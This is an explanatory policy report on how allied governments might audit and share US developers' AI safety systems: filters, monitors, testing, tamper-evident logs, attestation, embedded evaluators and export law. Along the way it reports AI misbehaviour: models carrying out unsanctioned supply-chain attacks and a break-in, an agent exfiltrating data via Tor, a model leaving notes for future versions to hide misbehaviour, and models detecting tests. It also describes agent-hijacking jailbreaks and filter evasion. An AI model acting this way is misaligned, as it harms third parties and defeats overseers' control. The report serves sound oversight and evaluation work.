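# Sharing AI safety systems with allied governments: the case for and against

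## What a developer can share, and with whom

Companies that build advanced AI models also build *safety systems* to keep the models within limits and show other people that the limits hold. A safety system consists of monitoring, access rules, tests, records, and safeguards that stop or limit harmful use. Several of the leading developers are American, and governments allied with the United States want to use their models for sensitive work. Those governments then depend on a safety system that a foreign company designed and usually runs. The company could publish what it knows about the system, let the ally test it, or hand it over outright, and people disagree about how far it should go.

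On 17 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it was supplying NATO with cybersecurity tools, according to The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity*. The tools come through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. NATO's technology agency, the NCIA, has run up to 300 billion tokens (fragments of words that a model reads or writes) a month through the models. OpenAI has also given access to ENISA, the European Union's cyber agency, and to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, while Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure. The work seems useful. ENISA and its sister body CERT-EU reviewed 27 software projects with several companies' models, and the software's maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 potential flaws they assessed, as reported in Help Net Security's *NATO’s AI cyber defense work hits up to 300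 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026).

Suppose a security officer at one of those agencies is using a model that can find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them. She wants to know that the safeguards would stop someone using a stolen login, and would stop the model itself if it went beyond the systems she had assigned it. In its announcement, OpenAI commits to NATO's principles for responsible use of AI but does not explain how an agency could test the safeguards itself.

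### The parts of a safety system

Her question has several answers because a safety system has several parts, and each can fail separately. The fullest recent description of such a system is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a public document on the tests and safeguards for the first model that OpenAI rates "Critical" for cyber capability.

- Trained refusals are part of the model's own behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, declined to write a tool that gets round the password store on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies, an example given in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).
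- Filters are separate programs that read requests and answers. When an ordinary user of GPT-5.5 asked for a working attack on a published flaw, OpenAI's filter flagged the chat for possible cybersecurity risk and pointed the user to the vetting programme.
- Monitoring follows a whole course of work. On Astra, one monitor reads the model's written reasoning alongside its actions, and can pause a conversation if the model starts making destructive changes that nobody requested. It runs in parallel with the work, so harm can occur before it steps in, as OpenAI concedes.
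- User vetting decides who gets which version. Since 1 September 2026 individual Daybreak users have needed a hardware security key, on top of identity checks and signed legal declarations.
- Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or of how well its safeguards hold. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones.
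- Records show what the developer knew and decided. OpenAI keeps an internal Safeguards Report, which its leadership relied on when it approved Astra's release. The public card is a summary that leaves out details useful to attackers.
- Incident reports explain what went wrong. AISI, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, often before release, has described how its own security monitoring caught data leaving a testing system through the Tor anonymity network on the morning of 28 July. Its staff began reviewing the AI agent's activity within minutes.

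Vetting changes how the other parts behave. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model that OpenAI reserves for the more permissive of Daybreak's two tiers, answered the same Mac request that GPT-5.6 Sol had declined. Even at the basic tier, Daybreak Blue, the share of tasks in which Astra completes a proof-of-concept attack rises from 2.4% to 92%, though it still fully completes only 3.5% of a harder set of advanced requests. An allied agency may therefore be using a version whose safeguards differ considerably from those of the public one, and the security officer would learn little about her version by testing the public one.

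### What "auditable" means

A safety system is *auditable* if someone other than the developer can check a claim about it using evidence that the developer cannot quietly alter. This definition draws on *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which uses "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true, and calls for independent third parties to do this with secure access to non-public information.

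Vagueness is most harmful in the claims a developer makes about its system. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November 2026, introduces the company's newest model for vetted defenders and describes it as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. That property may matter most to an allied agency, but before anyone could audit it, somebody would have to specify how often the model is supposed to stay in scope, on which tasks, and with which safeguards switched on.

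Results can also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI gives Astra a score of 0.998 out of 1 for responding safely to the most severe biological requests. OpenAI chose the requests and ran the test, which measured the model's own refusals without the filters. SecureBio's 82.9% comes from a version with safeguards in place. The two figures can both be right, since the requests differ and so does the judgement of which ones deserve a refusal. But an ally who had read only OpenAI's figure would have had a more favourable view of the model's safety.

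SecureBio tested a configuration that OpenAI supplied. Showing that the same configuration is still running six weeks later requires separate proof, such as a signed record from the computer's hardware of which software it is running. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them.

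They also divide assurance into four levels, and in January 2026 they put the best existing practice at level one and judged levels three and four not yet feasible. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception by it. So an ally that asks for an auditable system today can get some independent checking, but not enough to rule out deliberate deception by the developer.

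### Five forms of sharing

What the ally can check depends on what the developer hands over. The forms below run from least to most.

1. Published findings. System cards belong here, and so does the finding that AISI published on 28 September 2026: in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which means tampering with software that other people install. The ally gains knowledge of known weaknesses without having to negotiate for it. The developer gives up some reputation when the news is bad, and little else, because it decides what to hold back from its own reports. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

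2. Testing tools and methods. These need not come from a developer. AISI made Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. The ally gains the ability to run its own tests on any supplier's model. A developer that releases its tests gives up a private yardstick, and public tests age. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, and OpenAI thinks exposure to old flaws may have inflated the result. In one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one, and got in through that.

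3. Access for the ally's testers. Here the ally's own experts examine the model, sometimes before release and sometimes with safeguards switched off. The ally gains first-hand evidence. The developer gives up an early look at its product and a map of where its defences fail, though it gets repairs in return. The best-documented example involves the developer's own government. Testers at the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre (CAISSI, called CAISI until autumn 2026) found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. They then combined these with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). Access of this kind usually rests on one-off contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can strongly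 influence the timing, the scope and what gets published.

4. Hosted deployment with the developer's safeguards. This is the NATO arrangement: the ally uses the model over a network and the developer runs it. The ally gains a working tool, plus safeguards that the developer maintains and repairs. It can receive automatic alerts when the monitor suspects that the model is acting outside its instructions, but it sees what the safeguards do without seeing how they work. The developer keeps the model, the filters and the off switch. What it gives up is some caution, because it loosens restrictions for vetted users and has to trust that they are who they claim to be. OpenAI lists compromised accounts among trusted users as one of the threats it plans for.

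5. Local deployment of model and safeguards. The ally would run everything on computers it controls. It would gain privacy, continuity if relations soured, and the chance to inspect the system as deeply as its experts could manage. The developer would give up a copy of the model's weights, the trained numbers that make the model what it is, and with them most of its power to update, restrict or withdraw it. OpenAI's description of its hosted system also suggests how much would have to move besides software. Staff review suspicious accounts, and a rapid-response team deals with newly discovered jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. An ally would need its own people for that work, or a steady supply of help from the developer.

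### The developer, its government and the ally

Three parties help decide which form of a safety system an allied government receives. The developer wants customers and a good reputation. It also wants to keep its methods from competitors and attackers, but it benefits from outside testers, who find faults at little cost to it.

The home government, which has legal authority over the developer, is the United States in most of the cases here. It already has the access that many allies want. CAISSI has agreements with five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI), has run more than 40 evaluations, and receives versions with reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. It therefore needs an ally's tests less and has more reason to worry about what leaves the country. It can also forbid sharing that both the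 developer and the ally want, as the US restrictions of 2026 showed.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes risks that might worry such a government. Joint safety work could advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the partner catch up, expose sensitive information, or let someone plant a backdoor in shared infrastructure. The paper is about rivals, chiefly the United States and China. Deliberate sabotage by an ally seems much less likely, but sensitive information could still leak from an ally's network.

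The ally wants a capable model, grounds for trusting it, and room to change supplier, though OpenAI has no particular reason to share the last aim. According to Help Net Security, the NCIA's general manager, Dylan Browne, said that experience with the models would help the agency "evaluate competing solutions and make informed procurement decisions".

These interests conflicted in September 2026. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release but gave similar US organisations access, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The ITPro article adds that AISI had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays accounts from people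 familiar with the matter of concern in Whitehall and inside AISI. The UK was an ally with an expert institute and a record of working with Anthropic, but it still had no assured access to the next model.

### The safeguard and the model it guards

Sharing a safety system is different from sharing a capable model. A developer can share published findings and testing tools abroad without sharing a model. A government might also want only the filters, for example to put around its own model. The other three forms all involve the model, for practical reasons.

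Training builds some safeguards, such as refusals, into a model's weights, so nobody can share Astra's refusals without sharing the model itself. Other safeguards are separate programs fitted to a single model. Astra's activation classifiers detect patterns inside the model that suggest it is about to give a harmful answer, and pause the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. These patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes new classifiers for each one.

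Testing ties the two together even more closely. When OpenAI grades a jailbreak for cyber risk, it checks whether the jailbreak produces answers that its policies forbid, then runs ExploitBench to measure how much skill the model retains when jailbroken. A jailbreak that yields useless code is a minor problem, but testers need the full model to find that out. To see what the filters are holding back, they also have to turn them off, which AISI can do as a trusted testing partner. The most informative safety test therefore requires giving the tester access to the least restricted version of the model. AISI's July incident happened with the filters off and the open internet within reach.

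Some safety measures can be shared without giving access to the model they protect. OpenAI tests its misuse monitor on a fixed set of conversations, and an outsider with the monitor and the text could in principle do the same. Vetting rules and incident reports can be shared without any model at all. Bucknall and colleagues think that research on verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be well suited to cooperation, even between rivals. But checking the safeguards that matter most to the security officer usually requires some kind of access to the model.

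Supporters and opponents of such sharing disagree on four questions. Do a developer's safeguards prevent misuse once an ally has them? Does showing an ally how the safeguards work make them easier to defeat? Who can change the system, switch it off or take it back after the handover? Whose standard applies when the two governments disagree about what is safe enough?

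## How an ally could check a safety system

The security officer at the allied agency could use five methods to check whether the safeguards would stop someone with a stolen login, and each gives evidence about a different part of the problem. Developers already write safety cases and let in outside testers, and in autumn 2026 two of them began arranging for evaluators to work inside their companies. Engineers in other fields have used tamper-evident records and hardware attestation for years, but using them to prove to a foreign government which AI safeguards are running is still mostly a proposal.

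### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear operators and offshore oil companies in Britain write them for their regulators. OpenAI now has safety cases for models in training and internal use. In November 2026 it agreed to show some of the documents to Transluce, an outside research lab, according to terms quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

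For the officer's question, a safety case might run like this:

1. The claim is that someone with a stolen login cannot use the agency's account to build a working attack on a system the agency has not assigned.
2. The argument is that the thief would have to get past the hardware key, then the filter on requests, then the monitor that can pause the work.
3. The evidence consists of tests of the login procedure, the filter's results on harmful requests, and measurements of how quickly the monitor reacts.

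A reviewer looks for ways the claim could be false even if the evidence is true. For example, the thief may have taken a laptop with the key plugged in. He can then log in as a trusted user, for whom the developer has loosened the filter, so the theft weakens two of the three barriers. If the monitor needs ten minutes to pause a job that takes eight, the third barrier fails too.

The reviewer can also challenge assumptions that the developer never wrote down. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list several behind most AI evaluations: that the developer has thought of all the serious threats, that test tasks fairly represent real ones, and that testers got the model to show everything it can do. They want regulators to make developers state and justify these assumptions, and they think many cannot currently be well justified. In the officer's case, the developer's own staff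 may have played the thief, and a foreign intelligence service might be much better at it.

If a case survives this treatment, its conclusion follows as long as the evidence is sound. But the evidence may still be wrong or incomplete, because the developer wrote the argument and chose what to include, so the ally needs some evidence of its own.

### Testing with the safeguards on and off

The ally's testers can gather that evidence directly. They agree with the developer on a version of the model, send it requests they think it should refuse, and record its responses. Then they repeat the tests on a version with reduced safeguards.

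Testers need both the protected model and a version with reduced safeguards to tell whether an attack failed because the safeguards stopped it or because the model was too weak to carry it out. Suppose the protected model completes 2 of 100 attack tasks. If the version with reduced safeguards completes 60, the safeguards are blocking most of the attacks the model could complete. If it completes 3, the testers have learned almost nothing about the safeguards, and a more capable model behind the same filters could be dangerous. Testing only the reduced version would show how much harm the model could do if its safeguards failed, but not how the protected model responds to a real user.

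An ally that asks for the less restricted version also needs a laboratory that can contain it. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two testing partners had found incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the test's intended limits.

AISI already works this way, under an agreement that OpenAI describes as voluntary, and a developer can decline, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

The ally's testers may also know things that the developer does not. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, thinks outside assessment may be particularly helpful in specialised or classified areas, where developers can lack data and expertise. A military cyber unit, for example, knows which attacks would hurt its own networks most. But its test questions would reveal this to the developer, which could then train a model to pass the test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy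 is necessary for effective external evaluation*, treat the problem as two-sided, because the developer also has secrets to protect from the evaluator.

A good test result doesn't settle how a model will behave outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that results vary more when testers move from a single model to several agents working together. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, and Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests whether models deceive their developers, warns that such a model could look harmless in an evaluation and act differently in use. Apollo proposes deeper access, including to the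 model's internal workings, but an ally using a hosted model over a network does not have that access.

An ally should read a test result together with the conditions under which the test was run. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes common principles for reporting those conditions, so that people who were not involved in the test can interpret and compare the results.

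### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an allied agency is considering a hosted model with a filter on requests. All the figures in this example are invented. Before the agency signs the contract, its testers write 3,000 independent harmful requests, and the filter catches every one.

Finding no misses in 3,000 such requests would be a far better result than SecureBio got from Astra, but the filter could still miss some. If it misses a share *p* of them, the chance of seeing no misses in 3,000 is (1 − *p*)^3,000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than about 0.1%. When there are no misses, dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately the same bound. A single miss would have raised the bound to about 0.16%.

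The tests have to be independent. If the testers wrote their 3,000 requests by rewording 30 basic ideas, they may have closer to 30 tests, and 30 tests without a miss only put an upper limit of about 10% on the miss rate.

The agency then sends 10 million requests a month. One in 10,000 is harmful, because an employee is misusing the system or someone has stolen a login. The filter also flags 0.5% of the harmless requests.

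| | Requests a month | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,999,000 | about 50,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | about 51,000 |

Only about 2% of the flagged requests are harmful, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to one and the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. Cutting that false-alarm rate to 0.05% would leave about 6,000 flags, a sixth of them harmful, but a filter that flags less usually misses more harmful requests.

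The 0.1% bound holds only if later harmful requests resemble the ones in the test, and attackers have an incentive to make theirs different. An attacker can try new phrasings until one gets through and then keep using it, so the miss rate for those requests will be close to 100%, whatever the testers measured. The agency could pay skilled people to attack the filter for several weeks and report how long they took to beat it. That would be more useful against this kind of attacker, but it would give the agency an estimate of effort rather than a percentage to write into a contract.

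Somebody also has to read the 51,000 flagged requests, which at two minutes each takes 1,700 hours a month, or full-time work for ten or eleven people. Nearly all of these requests are the ordinary work of the ally's officials, which at a cyber agency includes the names of vulnerable systems and the details of open investigations. If the developer's staff read them, a foreign company sees some of the ally's most sensitive traffic. The ally's staff could read them instead, but then the developer has to rely on the ally to report misuse by its own people. Even if the ally sent the developer totals and confirmed cases only, the developer would need some reason to believe the totals.

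### Tamper-evident records

Records that nobody can quietly change would help here, whichever side keeps them. They depend on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different hash, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to produce another text with the same one. If the developer keeps the log of flagged requests, it could protect the log like this:

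1. The system writes the first entry, such as the time of a flag and the reviewer's decision, and calculates its hash.
2. It includes that hash in the second entry before hashing the second entry, and carries on in the same way, so that each hash depends on everything earlier in the log.
3. At the end of each day the developer sends the latest hash to the ally, which keeps it.

If someone later changes entry 400, every hash from that entry on changes too, and the last one no longer matches the ally's copy. The third step is essential because a developer that kept all the hashes to itself could rewrite the log and recalculate every hash.

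Checking a chain means working through the whole log, which is slow and shows the checker every entry. A hash tree avoids both problems. The computer hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, which the ally keeps. A million entries take 20 rounds of pairing, because each round halves the number of hashes. To prove that an entry is in the log, the developer supplies the entry and 20 hashes, one for each round. The ally uses them to recalculate the final hash and compares the result with its copy, without needing to see another customer's entries.

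Web browsers already rely on public logs built like this to catch fraudulent website certificates. Developers could apply the same technique to safety records without new mathematics.

The method shows that nobody has altered an entry since the ally received the hash, but not that the entry was true or that the system recorded every event. The ally can test for omissions by sending a few harmful requests of its own, noting the times, and asking the developer to prove that each one is in the log.

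Missing records make investigations harder. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, researchers from Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced models, visited OpenAI three times to investigate. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. If OpenAI had given someone outside the company daily hashes of a numbered log, the researchers could have known from the start how many entries to ask for.

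### Attestation

Even if the ally has tested a version of the software that it is satisfied with and holds an accurate log, it still has to check whether that version is running today. Attestation, the signed record from the server's hardware, can help it do so. It works in four steps.

1. The ally's computer sends the developer's server a random number, called a challenge, so that the server cannot reply with an old answer.
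2. A protected part of the server's hardware holds a measurement, usually a hash, of the software that the server loaded. It signs the measurement and the challenge with a secret key.
3. The ally checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, which shows that genuine hardware produced it.
4. The ally compares the measurement with the hash of a published build, meaning a specific version of the software that its experts have examined. Ideally they compile the source code themselves and get the same hash.

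If everything matches, the ally's computer sends its data in a form that only that software can decrypt. Engineers call this kind of hardware-protected processing "confidential computing." Cloud companies sell it, and Nvidia builds it into chips used for large AI models. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from iPhones, goes further by having the phone send data only to servers that can prove they are running software listed in a public log.

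Attestation would let the security officer confirm that the filter now on the server is the one she tested six weeks ago. A filter that misses a fifth of harmful requests would still pass this check. She also has to know what the measurement covers. It may include the program but leave out the model's weights, or a settings file that switches the filter off for certain accounts. It does not cover the staff who review the flags, or other servers to which the developer might send her requests.

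She would also be relying on the chip's maker, which is probably American too, and on the physical security of the building. Researchers with physical access to the machine have repeatedly defeated protections of this kind, and in a hosted deployment the developer or its cloud supplier has that access.

Updates may be the greater practical obstacle. OpenAI retrains its filters when attackers find a way around them, and each change produces a new measurement. If the ally examines every build before accepting it, it will run weak filters for longer, but if it accepts builds automatically, it will be running software that it can identify but hasn't checked. A sensible contract might allow urgent fixes to be installed immediately and require the developer to supply the code for review within a few days.

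The same hardware might ease the secrecy problem in testing. A protected machine could hold the developer's model and the ally's questions and release only the scores. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine ways to secure remote evaluations that look inside a model, including how to protect both the evaluator and the developer's data. Testing of this kind between a frontier developer and a foreign government is still a proposal.

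### Embedded evaluators

The other methods mostly concern a finished system. An embedded evaluator, an outsider with access similar to that of the developer's employees, can also see how the company made the system and whether its staff follow their own rules. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version of a model will not be enough to judge whether it schemes (covertly works against its developers). It wants third parties to study earlier versions, the training records, and the developer's response to warning signs. Training records can reveal alarming behaviour. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* describes OpenAI results showing that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and misbehaviour from users.

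In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged "employee-like access" soon afterwards. In its principles from the same month, Apollo asks for access equal to an employee's. TecnoAndroid says this includes all relevant data, logs and documents, even unfavourable ones the developer would prefer to hide. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers also signed a public letter on minimum conditions. They said evaluators should not be owned or governed by AI developers, have other significant business with them, or take payment that depends on the findings.

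Anthropic had by then chosen its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work. OpenAI named four on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The main terms are these:

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two public reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
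| METR, at OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward); a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Selected models, tests, results and safety-case documents; approved researchers | Findings, but no results about internal-only models |
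| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Studies the inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; publishes some lessons |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Tests models and safeguards, and assesses alignment (whether models act as intended) | Comparable to an employee's, with details unsettled in September | Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators new to it |

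OpenAI's four agreements give assessors much less access than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. By December Apollo's own head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had treated the task as covering "one part of one model's training", if EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) is right.

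Funding raises different problems for Accenture and METR. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it would like the money to come eventually from a common pool or from governments. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. That seems hard to reconcile with the researchers' letter. METR explains in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its assessments but uses access and computing credit that companies provide. AFP reports that critics still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

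Evaluators' right to publish has improved a little. In a trial at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each placed one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that could not leave the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo, by contrast, can tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions and when OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo. But OpenAI can still withhold the supporting evidence, which could make it hard for outsiders to check how Apollo reached its conclusions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

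The summer trial is also the best evidence so far that access of this kind works. In three weeks, two researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI says it has since fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

None of this would answer the security officer's question. OpenAI's first assessments cover models during training and internal use, but she uses a version for vetted outside customers. thezvi observes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists this kind of check among the things embedded evaluators can do, and its result may be what an ally most needs to know.

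### Could an allied government hold such a place?

None of the five evaluators is a government body. An allied government could pay for its own evaluation, which Anthropic has said it prefers, and it has experts who already hold security clearances. AISI has years of experience testing these companies' models and does not depend on them for income.

The developers would have reasons to hesitate. Reuters reports that they fear evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals, and that the measures under discussion include barring evaluators from working at two labs at once and having staff watch them work. The two-lab rule would be awkward for a government institute meant to test several companies' models, especially if the same government is supporting its own AI company. An ally that buys the model is also both customer and inspector, so the institute would need to be separate from the ministry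 that signs the contract.

Staff time would also be a problem, because few allied governments could spare a team like Apollo's for four months, let alone one for each developer. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face investigators had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

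A more realistic arrangement might be for several allies to jointly fund an independent evaluator, agree the questions with it in advance, and receive a confidential report alongside the public one. One question could be whether the version supplied to allied agencies has the safeguards the developer describes. Faculty is an obvious candidate because, as Accenture points out, it already works for governments and defence clients, although its parent's business with Anthropic would count against it. Even the confidential report would have to omit details that might help attackers if circulated. The allies would also need the developer to agree to terms that OpenAI has not yet given anyone, and the US government might object to foreign officials reading the results.

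## Who must permit the sharing: US law and the disputes of 2026

An American developer may need the US government's permission before it shows an ally an evaluator's full report or lets the ally's testers use an unreleased model. Some limits come from export law, and others came from officials' private requests in 2026, which developers mostly seem to have followed.

### What counts as an export

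Most US technology with both civilian and military uses falls under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. A developer's lawyers would work through four questions.

1. Do the regulations cover the item? They cover software and "technology", which means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. They leave out most material that is already public.
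2. Is anyone exporting it? Sending software or technology abroad is an export. Giving source code or technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a *deemed export*, which the regulations treat as an export to that person's home country. Foreigners with permanent US residence don't count as foreign persons.
3. Does the export need a licence? That depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Most ordinary commercial software belongs to a catch-all category called EAR99 and can go to an allied country without a licence.
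4. If it does need a licence, does an exception apply? There are several for close allies.

If an engineer in San Francisco shows a visiting French official the source code of a filter, that is a deemed export to France, though it probably needs no licence. If she only lets him watch the filter block a request, she probably hasn't exported anything, because he has seen neither the code nor how to build it. An ally that wants to compile the filter itself, to check that its hash matches the one on the server, would need the source code, and sharing that code would be an export.

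### Published tools and research

The regulations don't apply to software or information that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. A developer can therefore post a system card, a testing tool or the weights of an open-weight model on the internet without asking BIS, and allied governments can download them.

A tool that the developer sends privately to one allied institute is not published, so the regulations still cover it, even though it reaches fewer people than a published tool would. This matters little for an ordinary test program, which the developer can usually export as EAR99. It matters more for software designed to create or deliver tools for breaking into computers, which BIS controls separately, and for software that encrypts an ally's data. Exceptions cover many such exports to close allies, but the developer has to check the conditions first.

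Research results are similarly exempt from the regulations, even before publication, if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. A joint project between a developer and AISI could qualify, but might not if either government could block publication on security grounds.

OpenAI has the right to redact evaluators' reports, and any passages it removes remain unpublished. Giving an ally the full report could therefore be an export if those passages contain source code or technology. A test score alone probably contains neither.

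### When defence-trade rules apply

The State Department administers stricter rules for defence trade, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. They cover items on the US Munitions List, technical data about those items, and help that Americans give foreigners in using them. A commercial model doesn't become a munition just because a military organisation buys it, so NATO's use of Daybreak would not by itself make these rules apply. A developer that adapted a model to guide a missile, or trained an ally's staff to use it that way, would probably need State Department approval. Since 2024 an exemption has let approved organisations in Britain and Australia receive many defence items without individual licences.

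If the Commerce Department's AI testing centre or an intelligence agency classifies what it learned from testing a model, even the model's developer cannot share those findings with an ally without the government's agreement.

### The "is-informed" letter

Commerce can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a letter from BIS, which lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. The requirement can take effect immediately, without a published rule or public comment. According to an article in the National Law Review, Nvidia received one in April 2025 about sales of its H20 chips to China, and the only public record was Nvidia's own filing to investors.

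Commerce used the same method on Anthropic in June 2026. Lawyers at the firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identify two legal grounds in that letter:

- Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 concerns "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It lets Commerce set interim controls on them. The government is supposed to identify these technologies through a process that includes public comment.
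- Section 744.22 of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither ground obviously fits a restriction on allies. Section 744.22 is about particular adversaries, but the June letter applied to every foreign person, which the Mayer Brown lawyers call unprecedented. The National Law Review article points out that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules.

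The government could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer can sign up for a public model under a false name. That argument is fair for Fable 5, which anyone could use, but much weaker for an allied agency whose staff pass identity checks and log in with hardware keys.

### Does using a model export anything?

Suppose the security officer works in Warsaw and the model runs on a server in Virginia. She sends a question to the server and gets an answer back, but the weights and source code stay in Virginia. It is unsettled whether anyone has exported anything.

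In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website after the June letter, according to the Mondaq article. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the agency lacked that power. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), an analysis published by the Harvard Law Review pointed out that the software never leaves the country.

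In the June letter, Commerce treated access to the model as a "release" of controlled technology. That is correct only if the model is technology in the legal sense, meaning information needed to develop, produce or use another item. The Mayer Brown lawyers found no such item named in the letter. The legal definition of technology does include the word "models", but the wording dates from 1996 or earlier.

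The government might have a better argument based on the model's answers. If the model writes the officer a working attack on a piece of software, that code does cross the border, and it could itself be a controlled item. Mayer Brown considers a similar, narrow reading of the letter, in which BIS was worried about what the models could produce. On this reading, whether an export occurs depends on the answer, so a filter that blocks dangerous answers would also reduce the legal risk. But AISI's most useful tests require a model with its filters turned off, so those tests would be the hardest to defend.

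Based on BIS's own opinions, the argument that ordinary hosted use exports nothing seems stronger, but no court has decided the question. The one lawsuit that might have led to a ruling ended before the court could issue one.

### The June shutdown

In April 2026 the White House opposed wider access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI developers and the government.

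A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of cyber defenders in a programme called Project Glasswing. A British minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to both versions before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

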